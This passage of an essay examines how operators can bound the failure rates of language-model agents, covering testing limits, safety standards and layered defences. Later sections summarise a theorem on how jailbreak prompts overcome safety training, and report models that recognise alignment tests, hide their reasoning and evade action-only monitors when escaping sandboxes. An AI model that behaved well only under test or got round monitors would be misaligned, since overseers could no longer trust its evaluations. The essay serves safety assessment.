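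If all the layers must work, overlap between their failures slightly reduces the risk, because the failures fall in fewer runs. If the layers are backups, overlap can raise the risk from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 1,000. Bensalem and colleagues confuse the two cases when they warn that their own system becomes riskier as more failures coincide. That is true of backups, but their system needs every layer to work, so its risk falls if each layer's failure rate stays fixed.

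One suggestion for making layers fail separately is to have the functional layer use a physical model of the robot that has nothing in common with the language model. Another is to use a different language model in each layer. This second approach is weaker because language models share much of their training data, and the nine models in Kohli's experiment were equivalent to only about two independent voters.

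Engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers three programs that vote on every output, each written by a different team from the same specification. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two programs fail together is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1% per hour.

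Testing can't settle whether programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would report a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

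### How rare a failure testing can rule out

Butler and Finelli's main argument concerns the failure rates required of life-critical systems. If a system is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, the average time between failures is 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

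Even if engineers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the trend, reaching the target failure rate can take too long to be practical. In data that Butler and Finelli analyse, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

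Systems that rarely make a decision and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. A system with one input a month and a test that takes a tenth of a second would need only about 16 days of testing. Language-model agents are slower. At ten minutes per decision, the same number of tests would take about 260 years, or three months with 1,000 copies running in parallel. The operator would also need about 14 million realistic test cases, which may be harder to obtain than the computing time.

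Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). Ashmore argues that quantifying reliability helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that it can be done in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one.

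These views are compatible, because the difficulty of testing a bound depends on the target failure rate. If a refund agent can lose at most €500 a day, a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 runs may be good enough, and about 3,000 runs without a violation can support that bound. No practical test could support a bound of one failure in a billion flights.

### What safety standards accept

Safety standards accept failure probabilities for hardware. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of safety. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. Parts wear out, so a manufacturer can estimate these rates by running many copies of each component and combining the results.

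Software doesn't wear out; as Butler and Finelli explain, a fault is in the program from the start, and the failures look random only because the inputs arrive at random. Standards therefore treat software faults as systematic and mostly regulate how engineers specify, write, test and document the program. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets stricter requirements for functions whose failure would be more serious, but doesn't assign the software a failure rate.

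A language-model agent can fail both randomly and systematically. If it misreads a refund rule in 1% of runs, its failures resemble random hardware failures, and an operator can estimate the rate by repeating the task. If it learned the wrong rule in training, every copy makes the same mistake. Unlike valves, which wear out at different times, a thousand copies of an agent can all fail at once, for example when a supplier changes its invoices.

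Specialists in functional safety, which covers equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, doubt that neural networks can meet the existing software rules. Chambers (2025) quotes a message from the safety engineer Peter Ladkin in the mailing-list post *AI Hallucination Cases*. Ladkin says that none of the people he knows who are working on the next edition of IEC 61508 sees a way for a deep neural network to satisfy the standard's software part. He says many of them are instead drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on using "encapsulated" networks in critical systems.

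Aviation regulators have been cautious too. In 2024, the European regulator, EASA, published guidance for machine learning that assists a person or works alongside one, and limited it to models that stop learning before approval. The US regulator's roadmap from the same year also separates models that have stopped learning from those that continue. This distinction is less clear for an agent that saves notes for later runs, because its behaviour can change after approval even if its model is fixed.

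### Whether a stochastic model should hold a critical function

Rivelli (2025) argues in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* that language models should not directly control critical systems. Hospitals and airlines make their staff follow checklists because people are unreliable, so Rivelli finds it paradoxical to hand the same work to a machine that is also probabilistic. He proposes that a language model instead write a deterministic program. Engineers would test the program's modules and, where possible, prove the most critical ones correct. People would then decide whether to use the program, and an ordinary computer would run it.

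This lets engineers examine the exact program that will run before it does anything. The model's randomness affects only the program's design. In the shop, a model would write the refund rules once, and a person could read them before the first customer arrived.

Rivelli concedes that the behaviour of some deterministic programs is impossible to predict without running them, and that rules may be too rigid for poorly defined problems such as managing an economy, where neural networks might be necessary after all. Rivelli also concedes that a sufficiently advanced and deceptive model could get round these precautions.

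IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. In July 2025, Ladkin's short answer to whether code from a language model could meet the standards was "no". Better models may produce better documents, but somebody still has to verify that they are true.

Chambers points to a difficulty for any simple safety program. In a chemical plant, reliable instruments measure the temperature and pressure, so a separate safety system can shut the plant down when either gets too high. A self-driving car has no comparable instrument for detecting a child behind a van. It needs a neural network to interpret its camera images, so its safety system depends on the kind of component it was supposed to guard against.

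Bensalem and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no guarantee where one is possible, but think a guarantee for a whole system should be probabilistic. Their best argument is that sensors are noisy and the system's surroundings change, so even a proof about a deterministic controller rests on assumptions that hold only with some probability. Making the model deterministic would not remove that uncertainty.

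The paper goes too far when it says that a language model's randomness makes a yes-or-no guarantee for the system "ill-defined". A refund limit of €500 a day is such a guarantee, and it holds for any model. The claim is more plausible for rules such as "refund only damaged goods", which no simple program can check. The paper also acknowledges that its architecture certifies safety but not usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action would pass.

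A third approach aims for guarantees that cover situations nobody has tested. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within that world model. If certainty isn't possible, the proof can bound the probability of harm.

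Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, which is often too complicated to describe precisely enough. If a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most 1 in a million per day, but the world model is wrong on 1% of days, the proof only guarantees that the chance of harm is at most about 1% per day. Showing that the world model is wrong less than once in a million days would require a huge amount of testing, which is the problem Butler and Finelli described.

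The proposals are easier to reconcile for a particular function than in general. A deterministic program is the better choice if people can write down the rule and if reliable instruments or records supply the facts. If the function depends on interpreting a photograph or a customer's complaint, Rivelli's program would need a probabilistic component too, and the operator would have to estimate how often that component is wrong.

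### When inputs or models change

A bound from tests applies to the kinds of task in those tests. Suppose the purchasing agent breaks a rule in at most 1% of orders from familiar suppliers, and then 5% of its orders start coming from suppliers of a new kind. In the worst case it breaks the rule on all of those, so the bound rises to

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 5\% \approx 6\%$$

Bensalem and colleagues want contracts that weaken gradually in this way, instead of becoming void as soon as an assumption fails. That requires a measure of how far the new situation is from the approved one. The share of unfamiliar suppliers is a crude measure here, but nobody has a good measure of how much texts differ in meaning.

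The operator also has to notice the change. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which language models missed 12% of requests outside their approved subject, and 71% when testers disguised them. Checking a supplier against an approved list is more reliable than asking the model whether the supplier looks familiar.

After a model update, the operator can keep the same structure of layers but needs fresh runs to re-estimate every probability that depends on the model. For example, the refund limit still applies, but the operator has to estimate again how many refunds are justified.

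### Prompts designed to break the bound

An attacker looks for the inputs on which an agent fails, so average failure rates say little about the risk from attacks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, such inputs always exist. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part, $P_+$, and an ill-behaved part, $P_-$:

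$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Safety training can make $\alpha$, the weight of the ill-behaved part, very small. But a prompt $s$ changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 in a million, and the ill-behaved part is 100 times more likely than the rest of the model to produce each sentence of the attacker's prompt. After three sentences, the odds that the prompt came from the ill-behaved part are about even, and after a fourth they are 100 to 1. The model then continues almost exactly as the ill-behaved part would. If training made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences.

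In general, the average behaviour comes within $\epsilon$ of the limit that defines the ill-behaved part if the prompt has

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences, where $\beta$ measures how strongly each sentence favours the ill-behaved part. In the example, $\beta$ is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Common defences lengthen the prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the operator samples 100 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs one extra sentence. Protective instructions at the start of the conversation increase the required length roughly in proportion to their own length.

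Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and used its text as prompts for the original model. Their fitted curve predicted that the original would start behaving badly after about three sentences of this text, and the measured length was similar. Adding protective instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theorem treats a model as a mixture, which assumes very little because any model can be written as one. But it also assumes that the ill-behaved part behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the other part however long the prompt gets. A model that has learned to recognise an attack and refuse whatever came before may have no such part. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how well real models fit these assumptions to future work. The attacker also needs to enter a long enough prompt, so a strict length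 limit could help.

An attacker also has to find the prompt. The proof draws it from the ill-behaved part, which nobody can extract from a real model, although the badly behaved copy was a good enough substitute in the experiment. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, suggests that the search has become harder. Between two generations of models, the time expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

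These results are consistent with the theorem but don't prove that its assumptions hold, and the theory is still at an early stage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the limits of today's alignment methods as "largely unaddressed". For now, an operator should assume that a determined attacker can make the model propose any action it can write, though fixed limits outside the model still apply to those actions.

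### Agents that suspect a test

A test can also mislead if the agent recognises it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but the operator can no longer assume that the test results will carry over to deployment.

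Test evidence does not cover an agent that behaves differently once deployed. Suppose an agent always follows the rules when it suspects a test, and breaks them in 10% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured violation rate is 0.4%. If it never suspects one in deployment, the real rate there is 10%, 25 times higher. More test runs would only measure the 0.4% more precisely.

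Reading such an agent's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to catch it. The AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older models did. In the technical report on these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

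An operator can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying real tasks with real data. The operator can also keep counting violations after deployment, using the betting method described earlier. That count gives evidence about how the agent behaves in real use, but only after the agent has had the chance to do harm, so the limit on losses has to be in place before deployment.

### Questions for a reviewer

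A good statement of a bound makes its assumptions easy to find. Kaul and colleagues list the assumptions behind AgentBound, their system for checking actions deterministically. The keys that sign the rules must stay secret, every check must finish before the action starts, and the records must go into a log that nobody can secretly alter. They also state that AgentBound does not defend against prompt injection or jailbreaks, so a shop that lets its agent read customers' emails would need another defence.

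A reviewer can ask the following about any claimed bound:

1. What exactly counts as a violation, and does the figure apply to a step, a run or a year?
2. Does the limit hold on every run, with a stated probability, or only on average?
3. Does it apply to the harm itself, or to a score from a classifier that may be wrong?
4. Which assumptions does it need, and what checks them while the agent is working?
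5. How many independent observations support it, and at what confidence level?
6. If it combines several layers, must they all work, or is one enough? If one is enough, what evidence is there that they don't fail together?
7. How hard did testers try to break it with hostile prompts?
8. Could the agent tell that it was in a test?
9. Which changes to the model, tools or tasks make the bound void, and who would notice them?
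10. If the bound turns out to be wrong, what is the most that the operator or anyone else could lose?
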